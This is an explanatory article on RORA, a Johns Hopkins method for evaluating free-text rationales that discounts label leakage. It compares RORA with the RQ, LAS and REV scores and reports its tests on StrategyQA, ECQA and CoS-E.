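# Daniel Khashabi and RORA: robust evaluation of free-text rationales

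## How rationales are scored, and how restating the answer raises the score

A free-text rationale explains in ordinary language why an answer to a question is right. People write these rationales for research datasets, and language models write them too, either as a chain of reasoning before the answer or as a justification after it. Extractive rationales instead highlight words in the input, so they work only when the input contains the reason. They fail for a question in CoS-E, a dataset of commonsense questions with human explanations, about what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. The right answer is "have fun", but nothing in the question explains why, so the annotator had to supply the everyday knowledge that a hamburger with friends usually means a good time.

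RORA, short for "robust free-text rationale evaluation", is a method for scoring these explanations automatically. Zhengping Jiang, Yining Lu, Hanjie Chen, Daniel Khashabi, Benjamin Van Durme and Anqi Liu, all at Johns Hopkins University, introduced it in *RORA*, a paper for the August 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Bangkok. The paper marks Jiang and Lu as equal contributors but does not otherwise say who did what, so its claims belong to all six authors. Khashabi is also a co-author of StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false commonsense questions that the paper uses in its tests. Chen is the first author of REV, one of the scores that the paper criticises.

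### Why a rationale has no answer key

Researchers have long scored machine translations by counting the phrases they share with a reference text. BLEU, the best-known score of this type, suits explanations badly. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) point out in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* that one item can have many valid rationales, and a good one may share few words with the one an annotator happened to write. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) also object in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that if the right answer is A and a model answers B, the model gets a higher BLEU score for an explanation that supports A, the human's answer, than for one that supports B.

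Researchers therefore turned from judging a rationale's wording to measuring how much it helps a reader predict the answer. This is called simulatability when the answer is a model's own output. The reader can be a person, but people are slow and expensive, so most scoring methods use a second language model, called the evaluator. The evaluator tries to predict the label, which is the answer the rationale is supposed to support. The rationale gets credit if the evaluator predicts the label better with it than without it.

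The easiest way to help someone predict an answer is to tell them the answer. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a StrategyQA question about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, whose label is True. The human rationale lists three facts: Chuck Norris is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. For comparison, they constructed one rationale that reads only "The answer is True" and another that combines the question and its answer into a single statement, that Chuck Norris could ride a horse. Both let the evaluator copy the label without giving any reason for it. In label leakage, a rationale states or paraphrases the label, so a reader can get the answer without using any reasons. A rationale can both leak the label and explain it, as when someone writes out the three facts and then adds "The answer is True".

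### Accuracy gains: RQ and LAS

The simplest usefulness score is RQ, for Rationale Quality, which comes from Wiegreffe and colleagues. They trained one model to predict the correct label from the question alone and another to predict it from the question and a rationale together, and subtracted:

$$\mathrm{RQ} = \mathrm{acc}(X, R \to Y) - \mathrm{acc}(X \to Y)$$

Here $X$ is the question, $R$ the rationale, $Y$ the label, and acc the share of test items that the model gets right. Human rationales raised accuracy by 7.8 percentage points on e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and by 21.3 and 19.1 points on two versions of CoS-E. Rationales that a model generated together with its answers lowered accuracy on all three datasets, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. A rationale that argues for a wrong answer can lead the evaluator to choose incorrectly, which lowers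 RQ.

The formula doesn't distinguish rationales that give reasons from those that restate the answer. If every rationale in a dataset states the label, the evaluator is right every time, and RQ equals one minus the accuracy from the question alone. This is the highest possible RQ on that dataset, so even a perfect explanation can't score higher than "The answer is True".

LAS, for Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability, is an attempt at a correction, and Hase and colleagues built it around the answers of the model under study instead of the correct labels. They trained a single evaluator and randomly hid either the question or the explanation during training, so that it could later make predictions from the question, from the explanation, or from both. An explanation counts as leaking if the evaluator can recover the model's answer from the explanation alone. The score sorts the items into a non-leaking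 group (0) and a leaking group (1), takes the mean gain within each, and averages the two means:

$$\mathrm{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}\Big(\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \mid x_i,\hat e_i]-\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \mid x_i]\Big), \qquad \mathrm{LAS}=\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathrm{LAS}_0+\mathrm{LAS}_1)$$

$\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the evaluator correctly predicts the model's answer $\hat y_i$ from the inputs after the bar, and 0 otherwise. $\hat e_i$ is the explanation, $k_i$ is the group of item $i$, and $n_k$ is the number of items in group $k$.

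Suppose that eight of ten rationales leak, with a mean gain of 0.25, and the other two do not leak and bring no gain. If the model's answers are also the correct ones, RQ is the average over all ten, 0.20. LAS is the average of the two groups' means, 0.25 and 0, which is 0.125. LAS thus reduces the leaking group's weight in the average from eight tenths to a half.

LAS does not remove the leakage, however. Within the leaking group, it still compares an evaluator given the answer with one that was not, so if those eight rationales only restated the answer, the whole 0.125 would be a reward for copying. The two non-leaking items also now carry as much weight as the other eight together. If the evaluator gained on just one of them, LAS would triple to 0.375, while RQ would rise only to 0.30. If all ten rationales leak, the non-leaking group is empty and the formula divides by $n_0 = 0$. Jiang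 and colleagues stress this last case because leakage is so common in practice.

The sorting can also be wrong. Hase and colleagues took the evaluator's place on 600 items, and judged 87 of the 214 that their model had put in the non-leaking group to be leaking. They had balanced the sample across groups, so the proportion does not carry over to a whole dataset, but undetected leaks still end up in the group that is supposed to be free of them. Even so, *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022), which used the plain accuracy gain, suggested that LAS might be the better choice because it gives leaky and non-leaky rationales equal weight.

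### From right answers to bits of information

Accuracy is a coarse measure for single items. If an evaluator's confidence in the right answer to a true-or-false question rises from 60% to 80%, its answer is correct both times, so accuracy does not change. Later scores, including RORA, replace accuracy with a measure of uncertainty from information theory.

Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure, doesn't account for how hard information is to use. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of intercepted messages in cipher. Someone with unlimited computation could decrypt them, so in Shannon's sense they hold as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, but they are useless to a reader without the key. Similarly, if an unlimited reasoner could always work out a question's definite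 answer from the question alone, then no rationale, however good, could add information in Shannon's sense.

The remedy is to fix a class of models $\mathcal V$, called the predictive family, and to ask what the best model in that class can do. The V-entropy of a label given some input is the lowest average surprise that any model in the class can reach, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label:

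$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big]$$

The infimum, inf, is the lowest value that models in the class can approach, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. V-information is the drop in V-entropy when the models are given an input. To estimate it, *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) fine-tunes one model with the input and one without it, and compares the log-probabilities they assign to the right label on held-out test items. The difference for one item is its pointwise score, and the average over items is the estimate for the dataset. Scores are in bits if the logarithms are base 2 and in nats if they are natural. An item can score below zero if the input misleads the model.

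Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the measure to cases where the reader already knows something. They were studying what the internal layers of language models record about grammar. A layer might record a word's part of speech only where the word itself leaves it open, and on its own such a layer would look less informative than a plain list of words. Their solution was to give the known baseline to both models and let only one of them see the layer as well. The difference is the conditional V-information, and for a rationale, with the question as the thing already known, it reads:

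$$Q(R) = I_{\mathcal V}(R \to Y \mid X) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X, R)$$

Jiang and colleagues treat this as the direct way to score a rationale, but it is as vulnerable to leakage as RQ. In an invented example, an evaluator gives the right label a probability of 0.60 given the question alone, 0.80 with a helpful rationale, and 0.99 with a bare restatement of the answer.

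| The evaluator reads | Probability of the right label | Gain over the question alone |
|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.60 | – |
| The question and a helpful rationale | 0.80 | ln(0.80/0.60) = 0.288 nats |
| The question and a bare restatement | 0.99 | ln(0.99/0.60) = 0.501 nats |

The restatement scores much higher than the other text, though it is the worse rationale. It gets 98% of the 0.511 nats that complete certainty would give. Accuracy is a coarser measure, but it would have scored both texts zero if the question has only two possible answers.

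### REV and the vacuous rationale

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) proposed a way out in *REV*. If restating the answer adds nothing, then the evaluator should have the restatement in hand before it sees the rationale. They build what they call a vacuous rationale, $B$, by merging the question and its answer into one sentence. "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" with the answer "refrigerator" becomes "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." The score is the information that the real rationale adds beyond this sentence:

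$$\mathrm{REV}(R) = I_{\mathcal V}(R \to Y \mid B)$$

Both evaluators read $B$, and one also reads the rationale $R$. A rationale that only repeats $B$ should score near zero. One that adds new, relevant content should score higher, and one that points to a different answer should score lower.

Jiang and colleagues object that the baseline can be too strong. REV can reward a rationale only if the evaluator is still uncertain after reading $B$, but $B$ contains the answer. If the evaluator gives the right label a probability of 0.99 from the vacuous sentence alone, any rationale, excellent or empty, can gain at most $-\ln 0.99$, or 0.010 nats. The possible loss is much larger. A rationale that lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.95, perhaps only because the input is longer, scores minus 0.041, a loss four times the largest possible gain.

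How far this objection applies depends on the dataset, and REV's published scores allow a check. An average REV score cannot exceed the average surprise left after $B$, because surprise cannot fall below zero. On ECQA, a collection of more detailed explanations for multiple-choice commonsense questions, human rationales averaged 0.79, so the average surprise left after $B$ must have been at least that large. This is plausible because the evaluator receives the sentence about mushrooms without the original question and its choices, and has to work out which word is the answer. On e-SNLI, the vacuous sentence says that one statement implies another, contradicts it or is unrelated to it, and those are the three labels. Human rationales averaged only 0.075 on this dataset. Chen and colleagues attribute the low score to the rationales, most of which follow fixed templates such as "A implies B".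 It is also compatible with the objection from *RORA*, that $B$ had already given the label away.

REV's evaluator never reads the question itself, so a rationale can also earn credit by repeating it. Jiang and colleagues report that a restatement of the question scores 0.436 under REV. The likely reason is that the evaluator can compare the restated question with the vacuous sentence, and whatever appears only in the sentence must be the answer. They do not name the dataset behind the figure, which makes it hard to compare with other REV scores, but a text with no explanatory content should score close to zero on any dataset. A human judge always has the question in view and would give no credit for repeating it.

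REV nevertheless did better than its predecessors in its developers' own tests. Chen and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate four kinds of rationale for 230 ECQA questions, first on whether the rationale justified the answer and then on how much information it added. The workers rated human rationales highest, followed by those a model wrote after seeing the correct answer, after choosing its own answer, and before choosing. REV ranked the four kinds in the same order, while RQ and LAS reversed the last two. RQ and LAS also gave high scores to vacuous rationales, which REV scored low, as expected from its design. This is modest evidence, since it covers only four categories on one dataset, and the baseline on that dataset leaves plenty of room above it.

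### Leaking is not the same as being empty

Hase and colleagues reject the idea that a good score should punish leakage. They write that they do not think leakage makes an explanation bad, and they estimate that human explanations leak about 85% of the time in CoS-E and about 97% in e-SNLI. Wiegreffe and colleagues used a similar method and got nearly the same figures. Their model, which read human rationales without the question, chose the right label in 84.8% of cases on the first version of CoS-E and 97.7% on e-SNLI. On the later version of CoS-E, which offers five answer choices instead of three, it was right in 68.6% of cases.

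These figures need careful interpretation because they count every rationale from which a model can guess the answer. Some of these rationales repeat the answer, while others give reasons so specific that only one answer fits, which is desirable in an explanation. Still, the figures show that filtering is impractical, since removing the leaking rationales from e-SNLI would leave only about 3% of the data. LAS keeps all the rationales but gives each non-leaking item about 32 times the weight of a leaking one.

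Human raters do not seem to mind leakage either. When Hase and colleagues had crowdworkers rate explanations on a five-point scale, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the evaluator could guess the answer from the explanation alone. LAS correlated poorly with the ratings. These results may count in favour of leaking explanations, or they may mean that casual raters are misled by the same shortcut as the models. The ratings are not enough to tell which, and validating a score against human judgment requires asking people specifically about new information, as the REV study did.

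Whether a restated answer should get the top score depends on what the score is meant to measure. *FRAME* (Chan, Nie and colleagues, 2022) tests how well scores measure consistency between a rationale and a model's answer. Nothing is more consistent with an answer than the answer itself, so Chan and colleagues hold that a bare restatement such as "The answer is True" should outscore every other rationale. But they concede that such a rationale reveals very little about anyone's reasoning, and they recommend that the field move beyond consistency scores. RORA is meant to measure informativeness, which is how much a rationale adds, beyond the question and the stated answer, that helps to justify the answer.

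RQ, LAS and REV date from 2020 to 2023 and used evaluators that are small by today's standards, but the problem persists with larger ones. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) uses large language models as evaluators and includes a trivial baseline that explains a prediction by naming the predicted class. In anonymised tests, where prior knowledge of the task helps the evaluator less, that baseline outperformed every explanation method tested.

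Given the human data, a score should not reject a rationale for leaking the answer, but it should give no credit for the leak. For the Chuck Norris question, the three facts should get the same credit whether or not "The answer is True" follows them, and that sentence alone should get almost none.

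## How RORA discounts the restated answer

Jiang and colleagues start from an idealisation. Suppose that a rationale $R$ consists of a part that leaks the label, $R_L$, and a part that does not, $R_R$. The rationale should then get credit only for what the second part tells an evaluator that already has the question:

$$S(R) = I_{\mathcal V}(R \setminus R_L \to Y \mid X) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid R \setminus R_L,\, X)$$

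The backslash means "without", so this is the conditional V-information of the rationale with the leak removed. In the Chuck Norris example, $R_L$ is the sentence "The answer is True".

The formula conditions on the question $X$, not on a vacuous rationale. In REV, Chen and colleagues give both evaluators the restated answer, which can leave a good rationale with little uncertainty to reduce. RORA's baseline evaluator gets only the question, as a human reader would, so the method has to keep the other evaluator from using the leak. The theory of V-information allows this because it requires that models in a predictive family be able to ignore any part of their input. Models that always ignore $R_L$ therefore form a legitimate, narrower family.

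RORA leaves the leak, $R_L$, in the text and trains an evaluator to disregard it, because the leak can rarely be separated cleanly from the rest of a real sentence. For example, "Chuck Norris is small enough to ride a horse" states the answer and gives a reason for it in the same clause. A small model finds the words that reveal the label, a language model rewrites them, and the evaluator learns from the rewritten versions that those words are unreliable.

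### Finding the words that give the label away

The detector is a small classifier that predicts the label from the rationale alone. For true-or-false questions, Jiang and colleagues use fastText, a shallow model that represents a text by averaging vectors for its words and short phrases. Their published code trains the detector from scratch, with a vocabulary built from the dataset.

Once the detector has learned to guess labels, a technique called integrated gradients measures how much each token (a word or piece of a word) contributed to a guess. It starts from a neutral input $x'$, such as a vector of zeros, and moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$. Along the way it adds up how strongly the model's output $F$ responds to each coordinate of the input:

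$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The contributions sum to the difference between the model's output on the real text and its output on the neutral text. A token's share of that difference is the sum of the contributions from its coordinates.

RORA then averages each token's share over the whole dataset and marks every token whose average exceeds a threshold, 0.01 in the main version. A word like "True" that points to the label in many rationales gets a high average. Averaging also helps prevent the marks from leaking the label. Attributions for True items can differ from those for False items, so if each rationale had its own set of marked words, the pattern of marks might reveal the label.

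Jiang and colleagues detect leaks with a small model because they want it to rely on shortcuts, not learn to reason from the facts. A more capable model could work out from the three facts that Chuck Norris can ride a horse, and its attributions would then flag those facts as leaks. They also cite evidence that attributions are more reliable for small models. In practice, a leak is therefore anything a weak model can use to guess the label from the rationale alone, which could include a good reason that is easy to recognise as well as a restated answer.

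Multiple-choice questions need a different detector because the possible answers change from one question to the next. For these, RORA uses an LSTM, an older and fairly small type of neural network, which encodes the question and the choices separately and picks the best match.

### Refilling the marked words for each possible label

Jiang and colleagues use the marked rationales to train T5, a language model originally trained largely to fill gaps in text. They adapt a procedure called MiCE, which makes small edits to a text to change a classifier's prediction. They join the label, the question and the rationale, replace only the marked spans in the rationale with blanks, and train T5 to restore the missing words.

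After training, the model refills every rationale once for each possible label, whatever the correct label is. This produces one edited dataset per label, $D^e = (X, R^e, Y)$, where $e$ is the label given to the refilling model. The true label $Y$ stays fixed, unlike in most counterfactual data, where the label changes along with the text. Ideally, the Chuck Norris item would come out like this:

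| Version | Rationale | Label for training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The three facts. The answer is True. | True |
| Refilled for True | The three facts. The answer is True. | True |
| Refilled for False | The three facts. The answer is False. | True |

The model also receives the question and the unmarked words, so it should change only the words that depend on the label. If the detector marked "horses" by mistake, the model would probably write "horses" again for both labels, because it can predict the word from the rest of its input.

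### Training the evaluator

The evaluator is another T5 model, trained on all the versions together. Its training objective comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which illustrates the problem with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so a classifier can do well by looking at the ground, and then fail on a cow at the beach. If the photographs come from several places, or environments, the link between cows and grass will be stronger in some than in others, while the shape of a cow stays the same. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore look for a representation of the data for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment.

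Searching for such a representation directly is hard, because each candidate requires finding the best classifier for each environment. Their practical version, IRMv1, replaces that search with a penalty. RORA applies it with the refilled datasets as environments:

$$\mathcal L(\Phi) = \sum_{D^e \in \mathcal D} \Big( \mathcal L^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\|\nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, \mathcal L^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 \Big)$$

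$\Phi$ is the evaluator, and $\mathcal L^e(\Phi)$ is its ordinary prediction loss on version $e$. The number $w$ multiplies the evaluator's output scores and is fixed at 1. Raising it would make every prediction more confident. The gradient $\nabla_w$ measures how much the loss on one version would change if $w$ moved slightly. If it is zero, the evaluator's confidence already suits that version. The weight $\lambda$, which is 10 in the main experiments, sets how much invariance matters compared with accurate prediction.

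Suppose, for example, that every original rationale states the right answer, and that the refilling reverses 70% of these statements and leaves the other 30% unchanged. The evaluator trains on both the original and the edited versions, using only the stated answer. That answer is right in all of the original data and 30% of the edited data, or 65% overall, so ordinary training would give it a probability of 0.65. This is too low for the original data and too high for the edited data, and the two gradients are –0.217 and 0.217. With $\lambda = 10$, the penalty at this probability adds 0.94 to the loss, while relying on the stated answer lowers the loss by only 0.09 compared with ignoring it. The total loss is lowest at a probability of about 0.51, which is close to ignoring the stated answer. If the refilling had reversed every statement, the stated answer would have been right exactly half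 the time, and relying on it would not have lowered the loss even without a penalty.

Because T5 writes its label as text, the paper calculates the label's probability differently in the loss's prediction term and its penalty. The prediction term uses the label's probability among all the strings T5 could write, which trains T5 to produce the label at test time. The penalty uses the label's probability among only the permitted labels.

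### From the trained evaluator to a score

The baseline model, $\Theta$, also starts from T5 and learns to predict the label from the question alone. The score is the average gain in log-probability over held-out test items:

$$\hat S(R) = \mathbb E_{(x,r,y)\sim D_{\text{test}}}\big[\log p_\Phi(y \mid x, r) - \log p_\Theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

RORA leaves the test rationales unedited. If a rationale contains "The answer is True", that sentence is still part of the evaluator's input, but the evaluator has been trained not to rely on such statements.

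In the invented example from earlier, the question alone gave the right label a probability of 0.60. Suppose that after RORA's training, this probability is 0.61 with the bare restatement and 0.78 with the helpful rationale. The restatement's gain falls from 0.501 nats to $\ln(0.61/0.60) = 0.017$, while the helpful rationale's gain falls only slightly, from 0.288 to $\ln(0.78/0.60) = 0.262$. The helpful rationale now scores far higher.

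The baseline doesn't take rationales as input, so the same baseline works for every type of rationale on a dataset. Each type has its own evaluator. The words that RORA discounts depend on the whole collection of rationales, so the same sentence could score differently in another collection. RORA might also miss a single rationale that leaks the answer in an unusual way, because averaging over the dataset would dilute its attribution.

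The subtraction also compares two models trained differently, since only the evaluator trains under the penalty. If the penalty made the evaluator worse at using the question, every rationale's score would fall, possibly below zero. It is therefore safer to compare types of rationale on one dataset than to rely on any single score.

### Why masking is not enough

RORA refills the marked words, although replacing them with blanks would be simpler, because Jiang and colleagues found in pilot experiments that models could exploit the blanks. English usually attaches negation to an auxiliary verb, so the grammar around a blank can reveal the missing words. For example, "Horses ___ eat meat" would need no word in the gap if it were affirmative, so the missing words are probably "do not".

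A second alternative is to use the original and the masked data as two environments and let the penalty do the rest. The paper gives a small counterexample in which the leak reads True, False or masked. If it is visible, it always gives the right label. If it is masked, the label is True with probability 0.9 when the reason in the rationale fits the question, and never when it does not. (The paper's formulas for the two environments are identical, apparently a misprint, since its text says that one is the original data and the other the masked data.)

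In this example, an evaluator can learn to copy the answer when it is visible and to use the reason when it is not. This rule is optimal in both environments, so the penalty is zero. But the evaluator will still copy the answer when it is given unedited rationales at test time.

Refilling keeps the evaluator from learning one rule for original text and another for edited text. "The answer is False" looks as natural as "The answer is True", so nothing in the sentence shows whether it was edited. If T5's edits had a recognisable style, however, the evaluator could still learn separate rules.

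### Can invariant learning be trusted?

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) severely criticise invariant risk minimization in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They analyse a model of data in which some features have the same relationship to the label in every environment and others vary. In the linear case, the method is guaranteed to discard the varying features only if there are more environments than varying features. With fewer environments, the best solution relies on the varying features. For true-or-false questions, RORA has only two environments, which are two versions of the data, but a rationale can leak the answer through many words, including "true", "yes", "indeed" and "not".

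The theorem applies to RORA less directly than one might conclude from these numbers. The failure can occur only if the average values of the varying features are linearly independent across environments. With two environments, this means that neither set of averages is a multiple of the other. Perfect refilling would turn every leak into its opposite, so the averages in the reversed data would be the negatives of the original averages, and the failure would not occur. It could occur if the refilling reversed some leaks and left others unchanged, because the unchanged leaks would predict the label equally well in both versions. Neither paper discusses this, but it suggests that the quality of the refilling matters more than the number of environments.

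Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that a non-linear model, such as a neural network, can satisfy the penalty almost perfectly on the training data and still behave like an ordinarily trained model on sufficiently different data. This is a serious problem for recognising cows in unfamiliar places. It is probably less serious for RORA, because the held-out rationales it scores are of the same kind as those used to make its training data.

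Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found a problem in the practical penalty itself. In their example, one input agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment. The other agrees 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. A predictor that uses only the stable input has a test loss of 0.18, and ordinary training gives 0.28. The simplified objective that IRMv1 approximates does worse than ordinary training, with a loss of 0.38. However, the two training environments in this example are very similar, whereas RORA is designed to make its versions disagree as much as possible about the leak. It is harder to dismiss their further finding that the method is extremely sensitive to random variation in the sample.

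The closest experimental evidence comes from Dranker, He and Belinkov, in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*. They trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and inserted artificial markers that indicated the right label in 70% of one environment's items and 90% of the other's. On test items where every marker was wrong, ordinary training reached 79.2% accuracy and training with the IRMv1 penalty reached 83.5%. A model trained without markers reached 88.9%, so the penalty recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Results varied between random seeds, and in some experiments with less data, several runs collapsed to near-chance accuracy. Such a collapse at least shows up on the training and validation data, so a user can catch it before computing a score.

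Dranker and colleagues found that the penalty helps most when the shortcut is common, strongly tied to the label, and present in a large dataset. A collection in which every rationale restates its answer meets the first two conditions. StrategyQA hardly meets the third, because it has only a few thousand questions, while the experiments with natural shortcuts used tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. RORA depends less on the penalty than those experiments did, because it edits the shortcut directly instead of relying on differences in its strength between environments.

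### Leaks that go unmarked and reasons that get marked

The method therefore depends heavily on marking and refilling the right words, and it could err in either direction. The points below are inferences from the design, not reported failures.

On true-or-false questions, the detector isn't given the question, so it may miss a leak that only the question reveals. For example, the rationale "A mouse is smaller than an elephant" merely restates the answer to "Is a mouse larger than an elephant?", whose label is False. But "smaller" goes with True on some questions and False on others, so its average attribution may be close to zero. If the word isn't marked, it stays the same in every version of the data and the penalty has no effect on it. The evaluator, which is given the question, can then use the word to predict the label. A low threshold reduces this risk because it marks more words,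 and the refilling model uses the question to determine whether to change them. Leaks that rely on negation, as in "Chuck Norris could not ride a horse", should be easier to detect.

The word "not" causes the opposite problem, because it can both leak the label and be part of the reason. Suppose the question is whether a penguin could fly over the Berlin Wall, and the rationale is "Penguins cannot fly." Negation is probably more common in rationales for False, so the detector may mark "cannot". The version refilled for True could then be "Penguins can fly," while the label stays False. The evaluator would learn from such examples to ignore "cannot", even though the rationale needs that word to support the answer.

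In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) explain why the two cases call for different treatment. A director's name in a film review is irrelevant to whether the review is positive, so a model should ignore it. A negation word does not settle the label alone, but nobody can determine the label without it. To test this difference, they erased features from the internal representations of a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Erasing artificial punctuation, which is irrelevant, did little harm, but erasing the word overlap between the two sentences, which is necessary, greatly reduced accuracy on the items they tested. This is evidence by analogy, since RORA edits text instead of erasing representations. But RORA's edits could be just as drastic, because they reverse a word while leaving its context and the label unchanged.

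Jiang and colleagues argue that when RORA marks too many words, the refilling model restores most of the extra ones unchanged because it can predict them from the question. This lets them use a low threshold without losing most of the useful content, and their tests with different thresholds support this. But the argument doesn't cover words that are strongly correlated with the label, as "not" will often be. In the penguin example, the result depends on whether T5 relies more on what it knows about penguins or on the label it has been given.

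## Tests on human-written, synthetic and model-written rationales

Jiang and colleagues tested RORA on three datasets. One is StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions from *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (2021). Answering them takes several steps of reasoning that their wording does not reveal. For the question in the title, a reader has to think of comparing Aristotle's lifetime with the date of the laptop's invention. The dataset has 2,290 training questions with supporting facts, according to *Rethinking with Retrieval* (2023). Jiang and colleagues joined the facts for each question into a single text and used it as the human-written, or "gold", rationale. This text contains the essential facts but does not show how to combine them. The team kept 229 questions, a tenth of the total, for testing.

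The other two datasets, ECQA and CoS-E, offer different human explanations for the same collection of multiple-choice commonsense questions.

For StrategyQA and ECQA, they also made three synthetic types of rationale. The leaky type contains only a sentence such as "The answer is True." The gold-plus-leak type appends that sentence to the gold rationale. A rewriting model produces the vacuous type. A good metric should score gold and gold-plus-leak rationales about equally, and both well above the other two.

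These tests favour RORA in one respect. Each dataset contains only one type of rationale, so either every rationale has the added leak or none does, and the added sentence always follows the same template. The invariance penalty works best on common, strong shortcuts like these. A real collection would mix leaking and non-leaking rationales, with leaks in many different wordings.

### True-or-false questions

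All the StrategyQA results below use T5-base, a small version of T5, as the evaluator. The scores have different scales, so comparisons are mostly useful within a row.

| Score | Gold | Gold plus leak | Vacuous | Leaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA without its three stages | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
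| RQ | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |

The second row gives the scores without RORA's correction. The subtraction is the same, but the evaluator trains on the original rationales, with no detection, refilling or penalty. The bare restatement scores 0.673 nats. An even two-way choice has ln 2, or 0.693 nats, of uncertainty, so the restatement removes nearly all of it. Adding the human facts to the restatement does not change the score.

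With the three stages, the leaky score falls from 0.673 to 0.038 and the vacuous score from 0.505 to 0.043, while the gold score loses only 0.006. The correction removes most of the credit for restating the answer and almost none of the credit for the facts. This is the strongest evidence for the method, and it eases the worry that refilling might destroy good reasons. The paper's overview diagram illustrates that danger with a question about whether dessert can be made with vegetables. In the version refilled for "No", carrot cake isn't made with carrots and carrots aren't a kind of vegetable. If such damage was common in the StrategyQA data, it lowered the gold rationales' average score only slightly. Rationales written as arguments for a conclusion might lose more than lists of background facts.

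The remaining 0.038 is a third of the gold score, even though the text contains no reason. The evaluator may still be using the leak slightly, or all four scores may have shifted because the evaluator and the baseline were trained differently. Giving the evaluator the same meaningless sentence for every question would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports no such control.

The older scores all fail this test. LAS is undefined for the two types with the added sentence because all of those rationales count as leaking. LAS also rates vacuous rationales far above gold ones. RQ gives both types with the added sentence 0.406. The evaluator was probably always right when given these rationales, which would mean it was right about 59% of the time from the question alone, not much better than guessing.

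REV scores the bare restatement highest and the human facts lowest. The objection that its vacuous baseline leaves no room for improvement explains only part of this. Adding the restatement to the vacuous sentence gained 0.147 nats, so at least that much uncertainty remained, but adding the facts made the evaluator's prediction slightly worse on average.

### Multiple-choice questions

On ECQA, the evaluator has to choose among five answers. The CoS-E column shows how the scores rate that dataset's human rationales.

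| Score | ECQA gold | Gold plus leak | Vacuous | Leaky | CoS-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 1.30 | 1.33 | 0.325 | 0.025 | 0.398 |
| REV | 0.284 | 0.271 | 0.013 | −0.010 | 0.128 |
| LAS | 0.365 | 0.373 | 0.425 | 0.506 | 0.198 |
| RQ | 0.425 | 0.432 | 0.402 | 0.432 | 0.235 |

RORA again ranks the types in the right order. The bare restatement gets only 2% of the gold score, but the vacuous paraphrase gets a quarter of it. The paraphrase's 0.325 is also close to the 0.398 for CoS-E's human rationales. CoS-E is known for poor explanations, and it also scores below ECQA on the other metrics, but a person would surely see a bigger difference between a weak reason and no reason. The paraphrase probably scores higher than the restatement because "The answer is …" always has the same form, which makes the leak easy to find and replace, while a paraphrase works the answer into a different sentence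 each time.

REV also does well on this dataset. It gives the vacuous type less than 5% of the gold score, a better separation than RORA's. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the missing question and choices, which leave REV's evaluator uncertain. The results for the four types on this dataset give no reason to prefer RORA to REV.

The fact that gold and gold-plus-leak rationales score almost equally is also weaker evidence on ECQA than on StrategyQA, because ECQA's gold rationales often leak the answer already. In the paper's example, the question is which town is known for disco. The gold rationale describes Rio de Janeiro's beaches, states that the town is known for disco, and then explains why each of the other choices is wrong. Adding "The answer is Rio de Janeiro" gives the evaluator almost no new information, and the two types get about the same rating on all four scores.

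### Agreement with human readers

Jiang and colleagues also had four language models write rationales for StrategyQA: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama2-7B and Flan-T5 Large. Each model received the question, the correct answer and the same two worked examples, so it was justifying a given answer rather than reporting how it had reached one. For example, the dataset's answer to whether the Great Wall of China could connect the Dodgers to the White Sox is True. GPT-4 gave a length for the wall and the teams' home cities, then ended with "The answer: yes." GPT-3.5 wrote that the answer was inaccurate and that it therefore couldn't provide a rationale.

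Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated the four models' rationales for all 229 test questions, with three people judging each rationale. They first decided whether it justified the answer. If not, it got −1. If so, they rated how much information it added beyond restating the question and the answer, from 0 for none to 3 for sufficient.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama2-7B | Flan-T5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
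| Human mean | 2.69 | 2.32 | 1.16 | 0.39 |
| RORA | 0.283 | 0.253 | 0.100 | 0.061 |
| RORA without its three stages | 0.501 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.102 |
| RQ | 0.316 | 0.311 | 0.121 | 0.071 |
| LAS | 0.161 | 0.215 | 0.084 | 0.027 |
| REV | −0.066 | −0.083 | −0.035 | −0.013 |

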